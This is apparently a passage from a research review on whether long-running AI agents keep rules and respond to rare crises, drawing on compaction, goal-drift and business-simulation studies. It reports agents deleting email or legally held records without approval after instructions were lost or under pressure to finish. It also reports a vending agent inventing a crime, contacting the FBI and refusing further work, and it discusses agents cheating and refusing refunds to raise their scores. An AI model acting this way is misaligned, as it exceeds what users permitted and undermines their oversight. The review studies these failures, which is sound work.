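Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on the inbox incident. An agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had to review a mailbox and suggest deletions, but wait for the user's approval before deleting anything. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. Once the record exceeded 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue without approving any deletions. The agent then deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions.

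Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries lost it (37 per cent), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it (8 per cent). When the user restated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. This may be partly because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional email and spam.

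In wider tests by Wang and colleagues, summaries kept 17 per cent of such instructions on average. In one setting, they kept about 90 per cent when the record was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the record grew towards 100,000. The summaries stayed roughly the same length, so a longer record left less room for each instruction.

These experiments do not show whether the agent misbehaves because the rule is gone or because the session has become long. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, separated the two causes for one model, GLM-5.1. With the rule visible in a full record of 5,900 tokens, the agent never broke it. With a summary that omitted the rule, the agent broke it 60 per cent of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations returned to zero. The missing rule clearly caused these violations, but a record of 5,900 tokens is too short to rule out effects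 of length in much longer ones.

Across seven models, Chen found that violations rose from zero to 30 per cent after a single compaction. The rates after compaction ranged from zero for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Much of the difference came from which model wrote the summary, not which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke no rules when it used its own summaries, but broke them 53 per cent of the time when it used DeepSeek's.

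The kind of rule also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for an organisation's own policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for prohibitions that models often follow anyway because of their training. The instruction to stop deleting backups and call an engineer is of the first, more vulnerable kind. Violations did not rise when Chen took the easy precaution of putting the policies in the system message, the standing instructions that the harness kept out of compaction.

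More capable models also lose rules when the harness compacts their record into a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long jobs such as rebuilding a program from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which accept about a million tokens, scored about the same whether the harness compacted the record at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. But the program-building task came with three rules against cheating, and on average the first summary omitted 0.9 of them and the tenth omitted 1.9, even though the researchers had explicitly asked in their prompt for constraints that should persist. Opus 4.6 dropped 0.5 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.7.

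Salle and colleagues attribute the gap between scores and rules to what an agent can recover. It can reread its files to see what it was building, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation if the summary leaves it out. In 44 real coding sessions they also examined, summaries lost 6 per cent of users' requirements for the product, 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. Similarly, the backup agent could tell from its folders that it should make copies every hour, but not when to stop.

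A missing rule doesn't always explain a violation. In the runs by Salle and colleagues, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

### Copying the routine

An agent's pattern of past actions may lead it to repeat them, even if it still has its instructions. In a stock-trading simulation, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents temporarily pursue profit before returning to their main goal of reducing emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents kept pursuing profit afterwards. They were worse at selling their old holdings than at choosing new ones.

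The researchers then replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the effect disappeared. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense. The more nonsense the record contained, the less the agents returned to their task. This suggests copying matters more than distance from the original instructions. But most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

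Those experiments used models from 2024. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found in *Inherited Goal Drift* that newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to change course. But many of the same models drifted from the goal when they continued from a record in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted.

Another of their tests more closely resembles an agent's own routine. A model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers edited its system message to require lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and Sonnet 4.5 usually did too when it reasoned in writing before acting. The backup agent also faces an unannounced change in a familiar setting,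 though a damaged file is harder to recognise than a new instruction.

Past mistakes can lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to look up numbers and keep a running total, and inserted a chosen share of errors into the record of earlier answers. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at the 100th turn than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors. Larger models were no less affected by these errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. The backup agent's past deletions were all correct, so its record contains no such errors. Its next deletion is wrong only because the situation has changed.

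Small models can repeat their earlier actions even when those actions have failed. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), after a small model sees a tool call fail, the same call often becomes its most likely next action. *DeLoop* (2026) reports that in about 70 per cent of tasks, Qwen3-8B tried to repeat a call it had already made, even when the harness refused to run it again. In most jobs, such repetition soon becomes obvious. But the backup agent is supposed to repeat itself in 9,999 hours out of 10,000, so the same tendency could go unnoticed until the one hour when it does harm.

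### Pressure to finish

An agent may also recognise a problem but carry on because it was instructed to finish. Developers encourage this persistence because it improves results on long tasks.

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) wrote three tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to bring a store of records below a size limit. Deleting everything the rules allowed was not enough, so the agent could reach the limit only by deleting records under a legal hold. The safe choice was to stop and report the problem.

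The researchers ran each task with and without extra pressure to persist. The pressure was an instruction to see the task through and up to six reminders if the agent tried to stop early. Under pressure, the share of episodes with violations rose from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent across four models, and from zero to 27.1 per cent for the only commercial one.

Lee and colleagues then added scripted users while keeping the pressure in place. The table shows the results for the three open-weight models.

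| User | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
| Says they trust the agent and tells it to keep going | 65.3% |
| Silent, or simply agrees | 47–49% |
| Asks the agent to justify each step | 41.7% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that violations stay high whenever oversight is "quiet", which covers silent, agreeing and trusting users. The rate with an agreeing user, near 48 per cent, is high, but it is much closer to the rate with a questioning user than to the rate with a trusting one. Most of the contrast therefore comes from users who hand over responsibility. The fall from 68.8 per cent with a silent user to about 48 per cent with an agreeing one is also hard to interpret, because the silent episodes lacked the approval step that all the others included.

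This study did not vary the length of the routine, so it doesn't show that persistence grows over time, but it does show why a long-running agent could fail even when it can see the rule. If the backup agent is ordered to free disk space without fail, it has a reason to delete the last good copy.

### Is "fatigue" a useful idea?

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, propose measuring a model's decline while it writes. Their Fatigue Index combines three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1:

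FI = 0.40*A* + 0.35*E* + 0.25*D*

*A* rises as the model gives less weight to its prompt. *E* rises when its next-token predictions become too certain or too uncertain, and *D* rises as its internal state moves away from where it was at the end of the prompt.

In tests on three sets of questions, the index correlated strongly with repetitive text, at 0.82 to 0.86. It separated highly repetitive outputs from others with a score of 0.976, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the uncertainty signal alone scored 0.954. The attention signal, which has the largest weight in the formula, scored 0.31, worse than chance. Repetitive text also tends to be predictable, so some of the correlation follows from how the index is defined.

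The evidence has little bearing on agents. The nine models had 1 to 13 billion parameters, used no tools and wrote at most 120 tokens, about a paragraph. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens. It tracks changes within one output, whereas an agent's three weeks of work consist of many separate outputs. Marwah and colleagues say that "fatigue" is an analogy and warn against taking it literally. For agents, the word also wrongly implies that the remedy is rest. Restoring one rule cut the violation rate of Chen's agent from 60 per cent to zero.

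### The comparison with human vigilance

People keeping watch detect fewer rare signals as the watch goes on. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of how models respond to rare anomalies, uses research on this decline as a source of hypotheses, without claiming that the mechanism is the same in models. This caution is justified because a long watch combines length, monotony and rarity, and experiments on models seldom separate the three.

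Experiments by Chroma and by Hadeliya and colleagues varied context length, mostly with filler that looked nothing like a repetitive log. Shen and colleagues added conversation about other subjects. The trading simulations do contain long runs of similar actions, but they tested whether agents followed a change in their goals, rather than whether they spotted an anomaly. None of these experiments varied how often critical events occurred, and most counted only failures to follow a rule or complete a task, not false alarms. They therefore can't show whether an agent that has seen 500 good backups becomes worse at recognising a bad one or just requires more evidence before reporting it.

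### Newer models

Some of the effects have weakened as models have improved. Most of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested no longer abandoned their goals under ordinary pressure. Reasoning before answering removed the effect of past errors. Compaction barely lowered the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

Overlooked rules are a more persistent problem. GPT-5.5, the newest model from a leading American company in these experiments, had a higher GHOST rate than DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi-K2.6, though the confidence intervals overlap. This may be partly because GPT-5.5 completes more tasks, and the measure counts only completed ones. An agent that stops halfway through cleaning an inbox has fewer chances to delete the wrong email. It is unclear whether GPT-5.5's successors still overlook rules in this way. Whether they still lose instructions will depend on their harnesses as well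 as the models.

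## What do simulations of months of work show about crises?

Several benchmarks have an agent run a simulated business for simulated months or years, with problems along the way. This is closer to the backup agent's situation than answering a question at the end of a padded text. Some runs show in detail how agents mishandled crises, including ones that existed only in the agent's own messages. But the main result is usually the money left at the end, which is a poor measure of how well the agent handled those problems.

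### Long tasks and long waits

The best-known measure of how much an agent can do on its own is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For example, a model with a time horizon of 16 hours has a 50% chance of completing a job that would take an engineer two working days.

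METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and the agent knows from the start what it has to achieve. By this standard, the backup agent's critical decision is a very short task. An engineer might need five minutes to try restoring a suspicious file, so a model with a long time horizon could almost certainly do it if asked. The time horizon doesn't measure whether the agent will think to do it unprompted in hour 500. A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent worked for 16 hours. It may finish in a fraction of that time, and it doesn't have to do weeks of routine work first.

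A 50 per cent success rate is also far too low a standard for emergencies. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If its time horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). For a 99 per cent chance of success, *t* can be at most *h* × log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145*h*. With a time horizon of 16 hours, that is about 14 minutes. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, but the calculation shows roughly how much the higher standard can shorten the tasks an agent can handle.

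### The vending machine and the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an early and influential simulation of this kind, gave an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day to keep. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings. A second agent, standing in for a human worker, filled the machine on request. Each of these jobs is easy. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and a run took 5 to 10 hours of real time and about 25 million tokens.

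Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average, but it sold nothing in one run, and its lowest result was $476. A person who did the job once, for five hours, finished with $844.

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent assumed that the stock it had ordered had arrived, and it expressed alarm when the second agent couldn't fill the machine. It also wrongly believed that ten days without a sale would end the business. It wrote urgent messages to executives who didn't exist, then announced that it was closing down. When it noticed that it was still paying the $2 daily fee, it reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI.

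The harness answered any message without a tool call by telling the agent to continue its mission. The agent, which put its losses from the crime at $24, treated these reminders as further attacks and refused to do anything more because it considered the business dead.

This invented crisis is a false alarm, the opposite of a miss. In signal detection theory, a false alarm is one wrong judgement about one piece of evidence. The agent's first mistake fits that definition, but the agent then took its own alarmed messages as fact, so its evidence for a disaster kept growing although nothing new had gone wrong.

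Other models invented crises too, often from the same misunderstanding. The agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, but the goods could arrive later that day, so waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up by message 245 but recovered more than 800 messages later, after it rechecked the date of a delivery email.

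Testing whether an agent will invent a crisis requires a harmless oddity, such as a backup that finishes ten minutes late, and enough time afterwards for the agent to convince itself that a disaster is happening. A staged emergency can't expose this failure. These models are all far behind today's, and Backlund and Petersson did not measure how often they invented crises, so the examples show that the failure happens but not how common it is now.

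### Did a full memory cause the breakdowns?

The harness limited the agent to the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though the agent could keep notes. To test whether agents broke down because this window had filled up, Backlund and Petersson compared the day it filled with the day sales stopped. The correlation was only 0.167, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They concluded that growing input length could not fully explain the breakdowns.

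The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion because it rests on only nine points, each an average for one model. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore wide, from about −0.56 to 0.75. Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but filled its memory only on day 111, also has an outsized effect. Without it, the correlation is 0.81. Even that wouldn't prove that full memory caused the models to stop selling, since a model that gets through more days per message will tend to both fill its memory and stop selling later.

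Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, which suggests that the full memory didn't cause it to stop. But GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, so the amount of text in the context may still have contributed to failures.

### More trouble in the second version

Vending-Bench 2 adds more problems, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Some suppliers now act against the agent's interests, deliveries arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. Each run covers a simulated year, and the score is the average final bank balance across five runs. Andon Labs, which created both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year. Epoch AI describes even the top models' results as a small fraction of skilled human performance.

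The late deliveries are useful because the agent now has to tell real problems from the kind that earlier agents imagined. But you can't tell from the final balance whether it did, because an agent that panics over a late delivery can end the year with as little money as one that keeps waiting for a delivery that will never come.

### Recessions in a simulated lender

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent manages a lender's finances for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. Each month the agent can gather information and then take one action. It can ask for new capital, close the books to get an accurate picture of the company, or do nothing. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

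The simulated economy follows the real one from 2015 to 2025, with the dates disguised. The agent can look up past figures but not future ones, so it doesn't know when a downturn will come. New capital takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that requests it only once trouble starts may run out of cash before it arrives.

Han and colleagues tested eleven models and report that 16 per cent of runs survived all 132 months. The survival rates they list for individual models average 19 per cent. The 16 per cent figure seems to leave out Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half its runs. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, after conditions had turned bad. Two finance professionals tried the same simulation, and both survived after building up large cash reserves in the first 20 months.

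GPT-5.4 survived none of its runs. In one run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, it correctly noted at the start that new loans would use up cash long before they earned any. It dropped this concern after a forecast based on default assumptions showed cash rising. Across its runs, GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 per cent of months. This seemed to work for a long time. The company's cash peaked at about $39 million on average, well over twice the starting amount, so the company would have appeared to be thriving if the test had stopped then.

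The most surprising result is that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, survived four of its five runs, while its 397-billion-parameter relative survived only one of five. If the two models were equally good and five of their ten runs survived, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in five. The small model behaved more like the human experts, closing the books in 28 per cent of months, whereas the large one never closed them. The difference may well be real, but it is too uncertain to support any general claim about model size.

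### Which crisis, and which decision?

In *Procedural Graphs*, a follow-up from September 2026 with many more runs, Lu, Chen and colleagues ran four models 50 times each in EnterpriseArena and published the dates of three crises. In month 32, the share of loans that borrowers repay drops from 98 to 90 per cent. It drops to 60 per cent in month 59 and to 40 per cent in month 112, when new capital also becomes very hard to raise. The table gives the share of runs that went bankrupt in each period, calculated from the shares that reached each crisis.

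| Model | Months 32–58 | Months 59–111 | Month 112 onwards | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 26% | 8% | 44% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 14% | 2% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every run reached the first crisis, the mildest of the three. For three of the four models, most bankruptcies came after that crisis and before the severe recession began, so the severity of the shock can't be the main reason for them. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised no capital in any run and lasted 34 months on average, so the crisis may only have hastened a bankruptcy that would have happened anyway.

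In one run that Lu and colleagues describe, the decisive mistake came months before the danger was obvious. In month 31, Grok 4.1 Fast had $14.2 million left after losing $7.4 million in a month. At that rate, the money would last less than two months, yet its assessment was "no bankruptcy risk" and it carried on. In month 32, it had $6.2 million and requested $20 million from investors. By month 33, it was down to $683,000. It then tried to borrow, but the simulator rejected the loan request because the request to investors was still pending.

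At that rate of loss, the money had to arrive by month 34. Every delay from one to six months was equally likely. Even if the investors agreed, money requested in month 32 had a one-in-three chance of arriving in time, and money requested in month 30 had a two-in-three chance. To be certain that agreed funding would arrive in time, the agent had to ask by month 28, four months before the crisis, when it still had more than $20 million.

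In the same scenario, another Grok agent did ask for money early. Lu and colleagues had given it a procedural graph, a map of which steps should follow which, with advice attached to each. The agent requested money in month 27, received it in month 30, and immediately asked for more. It survived all 132 months. Across 50 runs, the graph raised Grok's survival rate from 26 to 40 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 6 to 34 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash still went bankrupt every time, although it lasted seven months longer on average.

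These gains may not carry over to other crises. Lu and colleagues developed their graphs from earlier runs of the same simulator, and its economy follows the same path every time. Advice to raise money in the third year works well if a downturn always comes in month 32, but it could fail if the downturn came earlier.

EnterpriseArena therefore measures preparation more than response. By the time the first crisis arrives, an agent without reserves may have no good options, and a test that started in month 32 would penalize it for decisions it never made. The backup agent faces a similar problem if the only good copy was deleted last week. Its critical event began when the first bad file appeared, and by the time someone needs to restore the database, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

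### Other ways to introduce a shock

Three more simulations from 2026 introduce trouble in different ways.

| Simulation | Source of trouble | Reported evidence about the response |
|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | A competitor improves at random times; the economy and customer demand change | Cash over time, including with a weaker competitor or none |
| YC-Bench | About a third of clients secretly inflate the work | How often agents accept these clients' tasks, and whether their notes list clients to avoid |
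| Emergence World | Optional staged attacks, shortages and breakdowns | Survival and behaviour in worlds that differ in the models used |

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), the agent starts with $1 million and runs a software company for 500 simulated days. At random intervals, a competitor's product improves and customers come to expect more. The agent is not told about these changes and has to infer them from cancellations and social media posts. They resemble critical events in some ways, since they come without warning and the evidence for them is indirect.

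Chen and colleagues tested the effect of these shocks by weakening or removing the competitor in runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing it made the task much easier, which is the clearest evidence from any of these simulations that a changing environment, and not just the length of the job, causes much of the difficulty. But part of the competitor's progress is a reaction to the agent's own improvements, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sudden shocks from that of steady pressure. It also doesn't show how quickly the agent noticed each jump or how it responded.

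In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs a simulated startup for a year, with no random outside events, and chooses which clients to work for. Some clients offer attractive pay, but once the agent accepts a job, the amount of work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failures. Failure to spot them accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies.

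About 32 per cent of the available jobs come from unreliable clients, and the instructions warn that some clients are unreliable, so this is hardly a test of rare events. It does help separate noticing a danger from acting on it, because researchers can compare the agents' notes with their behaviour. Grok 4.20 wrote down that it had one month of money left. With six days left, it accepted a job from a client whose jobs it had failed every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a rule to take one job at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best results, once took a job from a client it had listed as one to avoid. A grader who read only the notes would have credited all three with recognising the danger.

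*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where groups of ten agents share a simulated town. Researchers can use it to stage phishing attacks, sudden shortages and infrastructure failures, and to track whether the damage spreads from one agent to the rest. The paper's 15-day study, however, was designed to compare five towns with the same environment and rules but different models.

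Some towns collapsed without any staged shock. All ten agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast were gone within four days, amid violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini town had little violence, but its agents failed to coordinate and none survived. Agents can die when they run out of energy, so neglecting routine upkeep can kill them. All ten agents survived in both the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash towns, but the Gemini town had crime throughout while the Claude town had no recorded crimes. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report one representative run of each.

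### What a final balance hides

The final balance depends on both how well an agent runs routine business and how well it handles a crisis, so agents with different strengths can finish with the same amount. For example, an agent that earns $5,000 a month for a year and loses $30,000 in a crisis finishes with $30,000, as does one that earns $2,500 a month and loses nothing.

A complete breakdown can look like mediocre management in the final results, because an agent that stops doing anything also stops spending. In the vending machine run that ended with a report to the FBI, the agent wrote that it had $476 left. That is also the lowest final result among Sonnet's five runs, but it is higher than the average result of four other models.

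In CEO-Bench, too, an agent can evidently score very well without noticing a shock. A simple program that keeps prices fixed and adjusts its server capacity to recent use finished with $15.8 million, even though it cannot recognise a competitor's move. The best result from any language model was $12.6 million, by Claude Fable 5. The program did have an advantage, because Chen and colleagues found its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator.

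Sometimes the less safe agent even scores higher. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the procedural graph raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's survival rate from 44 to 58 per cent but lowered its average score from $79 million to $70 million. They scored each run by the company's average value up to any bankruptcy, so a company could grow fast, collapse and still score well.

Most of these benchmarks also have too few runs to measure rare failures. If an agent survives all five of its runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent. If it survives three out of three, the most runs any model has in CEO-Bench or YC-Bench, the bound is 63 per cent. Even if it survived 50 out of 50, the bound would be 6 per cent.

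CEO-Bench's main results rank models by the cash from their best run, which can hide failures. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second with $11.3 million, but its other two runs went bankrupt around day 190. Someone worried about critical events needs to know about the worst run.

Repeated runs don't necessarily add new crises. EnterpriseArena's economy is the same in every run. CEO-Bench's three runs per model share a random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, so the competitor's jumps probably follow much the same schedule in all three.

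An agent can also reach a high balance by exploiting the simulation. In the original Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies. Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier can reward unrealistic promises, so CEO-Bench uses fixed rules to determine almost all outcomes. Developers can still tune an agent to fixed rules, however. When the score is money alone, as in Vending-Bench 2, an agent that refuses a legitimate refund scores higher unless the simulator penalizes the refusal.

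The four business simulations also simplify time by advancing the clock only when the agent acts or ends its turn. An agent that receives alarming news can therefore think about it for as long as it likes without any simulated time passing. In a real deployment, a disk that is filling up would keep filling while the agent thinks.

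## Can agents wait, notice an outside event and respond in time?

In most tests of agents, nothing important happens until the agent does something. A bug stays in the code until the agent fixes it, and the simulated businesses pause while the agent thinks. An agent that makes no progress in such a test should try something else. But in other tasks the world changes by itself, and trying harder doesn't help. Reloading a web page doesn't put concert tickets on sale sooner, and the backup agent can't control when a file gets corrupted. The agent has to wait, notice the change and respond before the last good copy is gone.

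Several recent benchmarks test whether agents can wait for an outside event and respond in time, but the waits last only minutes. The results depend heavily on the harness, because it controls when the model can check for new events.

### Ten minutes of watching

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks in ten simulated web applications that resemble popular services, including ones for email, chat, music and share trading. A script plays back events in real time, so emails arrive and share prices move whatever the agent does. In 80 of the tasks, the user cares about one particular event. The researchers picked its time uniformly at random between 10 seconds and 10 minutes, and a coding agent then wrote the rest of the scenario around it.

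In 38 of these tasks, the agent only has to watch for an event, such as a share reaching $520, and tell the user. In the other 42, it also has to act, for example by opening each chat to look for an attachment or applying for a suitable job when one appears. The remaining 20 tasks look the same, but the event never happens.

The agent reports an event by opening a contact form, which ends the run. On a watching task, it succeeds if it reports at any time after the event. On an active task, it must also leave the application's database in the right state. In a no-event episode, it succeeds only if it is still watching when time runs out. The benchmark also records the cost of running the model and the reaction time, measured from the event to the end of the run.

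Without the no-event episodes, an agent could score well by guessing. An agent that always opened the form after nine and a half minutes would pass about 95 per cent of the watching tasks without looking at the page, but it would fail all 20 no-event episodes. An agent that did nothing would pass only those 20, so the baseline for the overall score is 20 per cent rather than zero.

### Sleeping or waiting for a condition

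Maldaner and colleagues compared two versions of the same browser agent. One had a tool that paused it for a number of seconds it chose, after which it had to check the page again, a method called polling. The other had a tool that waited for a condition the agent had written in plain words, such as "a new email to arrive". This tool compared the page's text with an earlier copy once a second. When the text changed, the tool prompted the model to check whether the change met the condition. The agent resumed only if the model answered yes or the time limit passed.

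The researchers ran both versions with GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting, first on the normal ten-minute tasks and then on the same tasks stretched to 40 minutes.

| | Sleeps, 10 min | Waits for condition, 10 min | Sleeps, 40 min | Waits for condition, 40 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 68% | 75% | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per task | $1.17 | $0.23 | $4.65 | $0.48 |
| Median reaction time | 42 s | 52 s | 39 s | 55 s |

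The difference in cost is clear, but the difference in success rates in the ten-minute version is less so, because chance could easily produce a gap of seven between two sets of 100 runs. The agent that waited for a condition passed five more no-event episodes and six more watching tasks, but four fewer active ones. One likely reason it did worse on active tasks is that its tool monitors the text of a single page, while many of those tasks hide the information until the agent opens something. With two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen 3.5:9B, the choice of tool made almost no difference to overall success.

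At 40 minutes the gap is 13 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. Most of the sleeping agent's failures at that length came from giving up early. In one of the logged ten-minute runs, for example, the agent was supposed to watch for a colleague's mention of the user, but it ended the run by reporting that it had checked the chats and found none. It had read the evidence correctly, so this isn't a false alarm in the usual sense, but it stopped watching too early and would miss the mention if it came later.

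An agent can miss an event because it stops watching or because it watches and doesn't notice. A tester who saw only the drop from 68 to 56 per cent might mistake the first problem for the second and call it a vigilance decrement. The two need different remedies, and the harness can address the first by not letting the agent finish. The agent that waited for a condition was slightly more prone to the second, running out of time without detecting the event.

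### Why polling gets expensive

The sleeping agent often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all, and its most expensive task in the 40-minute version cost $31.15. Polling can become expensive even at sensible intervals, because each check adds to the record that the model must reread at the next check.

Suppose an agent checks *n* times. Each check costs *c* tokens, plus *h* tokens for every entry in the record so far, counting the current one. The total is

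*nc* + *hn*(*n* + 1)/2

In a long wait the second term dominates, so doubling the wait roughly quadruples the cost. Checking less often saves money but delays the response. If the agent checks every *p* minutes, an event goes unnoticed for *p*/2 minutes on average.

*The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026), a paper from a company that makes an agent harness, simulated an agent waiting for a remote job to finish. When the model checked the job every 15 minutes and saw the full record each time, a 24-hour wait used about 152,000 tokens, 3.7 times as many as a 12-hour wait. When it saw only the current status at each check, a 24-hour wait used about 12,000 tokens, twice as many as a 12-hour wait. An ordinary script that watched the job and called the agent once at the end used about 200 tokens, however long the job took. The company's own product, which uses a second model to match events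 to waiting agents, used more than four times as many tokens as the script.

Although the task was trivial and each check was very short, the formula fitted to these figures gives nearly 4 million tokens for the backup agent's three weeks of hourly checks.

### Who does the noticing?

A trigger is the part of the harness that calls the agent when something happens. An agent that runs only when triggered has no record of the wait in its context. Unless the harness carries over a log of earlier calls, the agent's context can be as short in week three as in the first hour. With a short context, the agent is unlikely to lose its instructions or be influenced by a long pattern of repeated actions.

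The burden of noticing has moved to the trigger. If the trigger misses an event with probability *m*, and the agent mishandles an event it is called for with probability *q*, then

probability of mishandling = *m* + (1 − *m*)*q*

Hunt and colleagues measured *m* in a second simulation. Several agents each described in their own words the job they were waiting for, and when a job finished, the trigger had to find the right agent. A trigger that looked for shared keywords missed 52.8 per cent of 250 matches, because the event and the agent's description often had different words for the same job. A trigger that used a small language model missed 3.6 per cent and never woke the wrong agent. If the agents then mishandled 2 per cent of the events they were woken for, the overall failure rates would be about 54 and 5.5 per cent. Even perfect agents would lower these rates by only about 1 and 2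 percentage points.

That simulation was easy in an important respect, because in all 250 cases an agent was already waiting for the specific event that occurred. Suppose the company's trigger calls the backup agent when a new file is missing or less than half its usual size. A corrupted file of about the right size doesn't set off the trigger, so the hourly deletions continue and the agent that would have recognised the problem never runs. The agent would still get full marks on a test that starts by calling it.

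The company could instead call the agent for every new file. The agent would then see the corrupted file, but also about 10,000 good files for every bad one. If the harness kept a log of those calls, the agent would again face a long, uneventful routine. Choosing a trigger therefore sets a response criterion in software rather than in the model.

A fixed trigger doesn't become less likely to detect corruption over time, but if it misses one kind, it will miss that kind every time. A tester learns no more about the trigger from staging the same corrupted backup thirty times than from staging it once, so the test needs many different kinds of corruption.

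A trigger that uses a language model is more flexible, but it can evaluate only the input it receives. The tool in SentinelBench gives the model the changed text and a condition that the agent wrote before the event happened. If the agent is waiting for an email from a supplier and the bank writes to say that the account is frozen, the model should answer that the condition has not been met.

### Notifications on a simulated phone

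*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lets researchers adjust the triggering event. The benchmark simulates a phone with twelve apps and has 800 scenarios written by people, plus 320 variants that add disruptions or other agents. Events happen at set times or after other events. For example, a friend might reply one minute after the agent sends a message.

A notification policy determines which events the agent is notified about. The notifications go into a queue, and the harness adds whatever is in the queue to the agent's context before each call to the model.

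| Policy | What the agent hears about |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from its user only |
| Medium (the default) | Also emails, chat messages, other people's calendar changes, and updates such as cancelled orders and rides |
| High | Also events unrelated to its own actions, such as new products, discounts and flats for rent |

The agent can open an app and look under every policy, so running the same scenario under two policies would show whether it finds out about events on its own or relies on being told.

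In one scenario, the user wants a password forwarded to his father as soon as his mother sends it. The agent has asked her for it in a chat app and looks for her reply there, but she replies by email. Under the default policy, the email triggers a notification and the agent finds the password. If only chat messages triggered notifications, the agent would have kept waiting. Under the low policy, the agent would have had to decide to check the inbox without a notification.

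An agent in Gaia2 can also wait, either for a set time or until the next notification. The simulator then jumps from event to event, so scenarios that would take hours finish in minutes. *SCLATE* (2026) presents a newer agent-testing platform that can also jump its clock forward. It reports that the SCLATE platform and the original Gaia2 delivered the same events in the same order, within two seconds of the scheduled time, so jumping need not disrupt the timing of events.

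Jumping ahead saves testers a lot of waiting, but it also removes the routine activity, so a quiet month adds no more to the agent's context than a quiet minute. To test how 500 successful backups affect an agent, a tester still has to show it all 500.

### How fast is fast enough?

Gaia2's clock normally keeps running while the model writes, so a slow answer can arrive too late. One group of scenarios tests timing directly. In one of them, the agent messages several colleagues and has to order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes.

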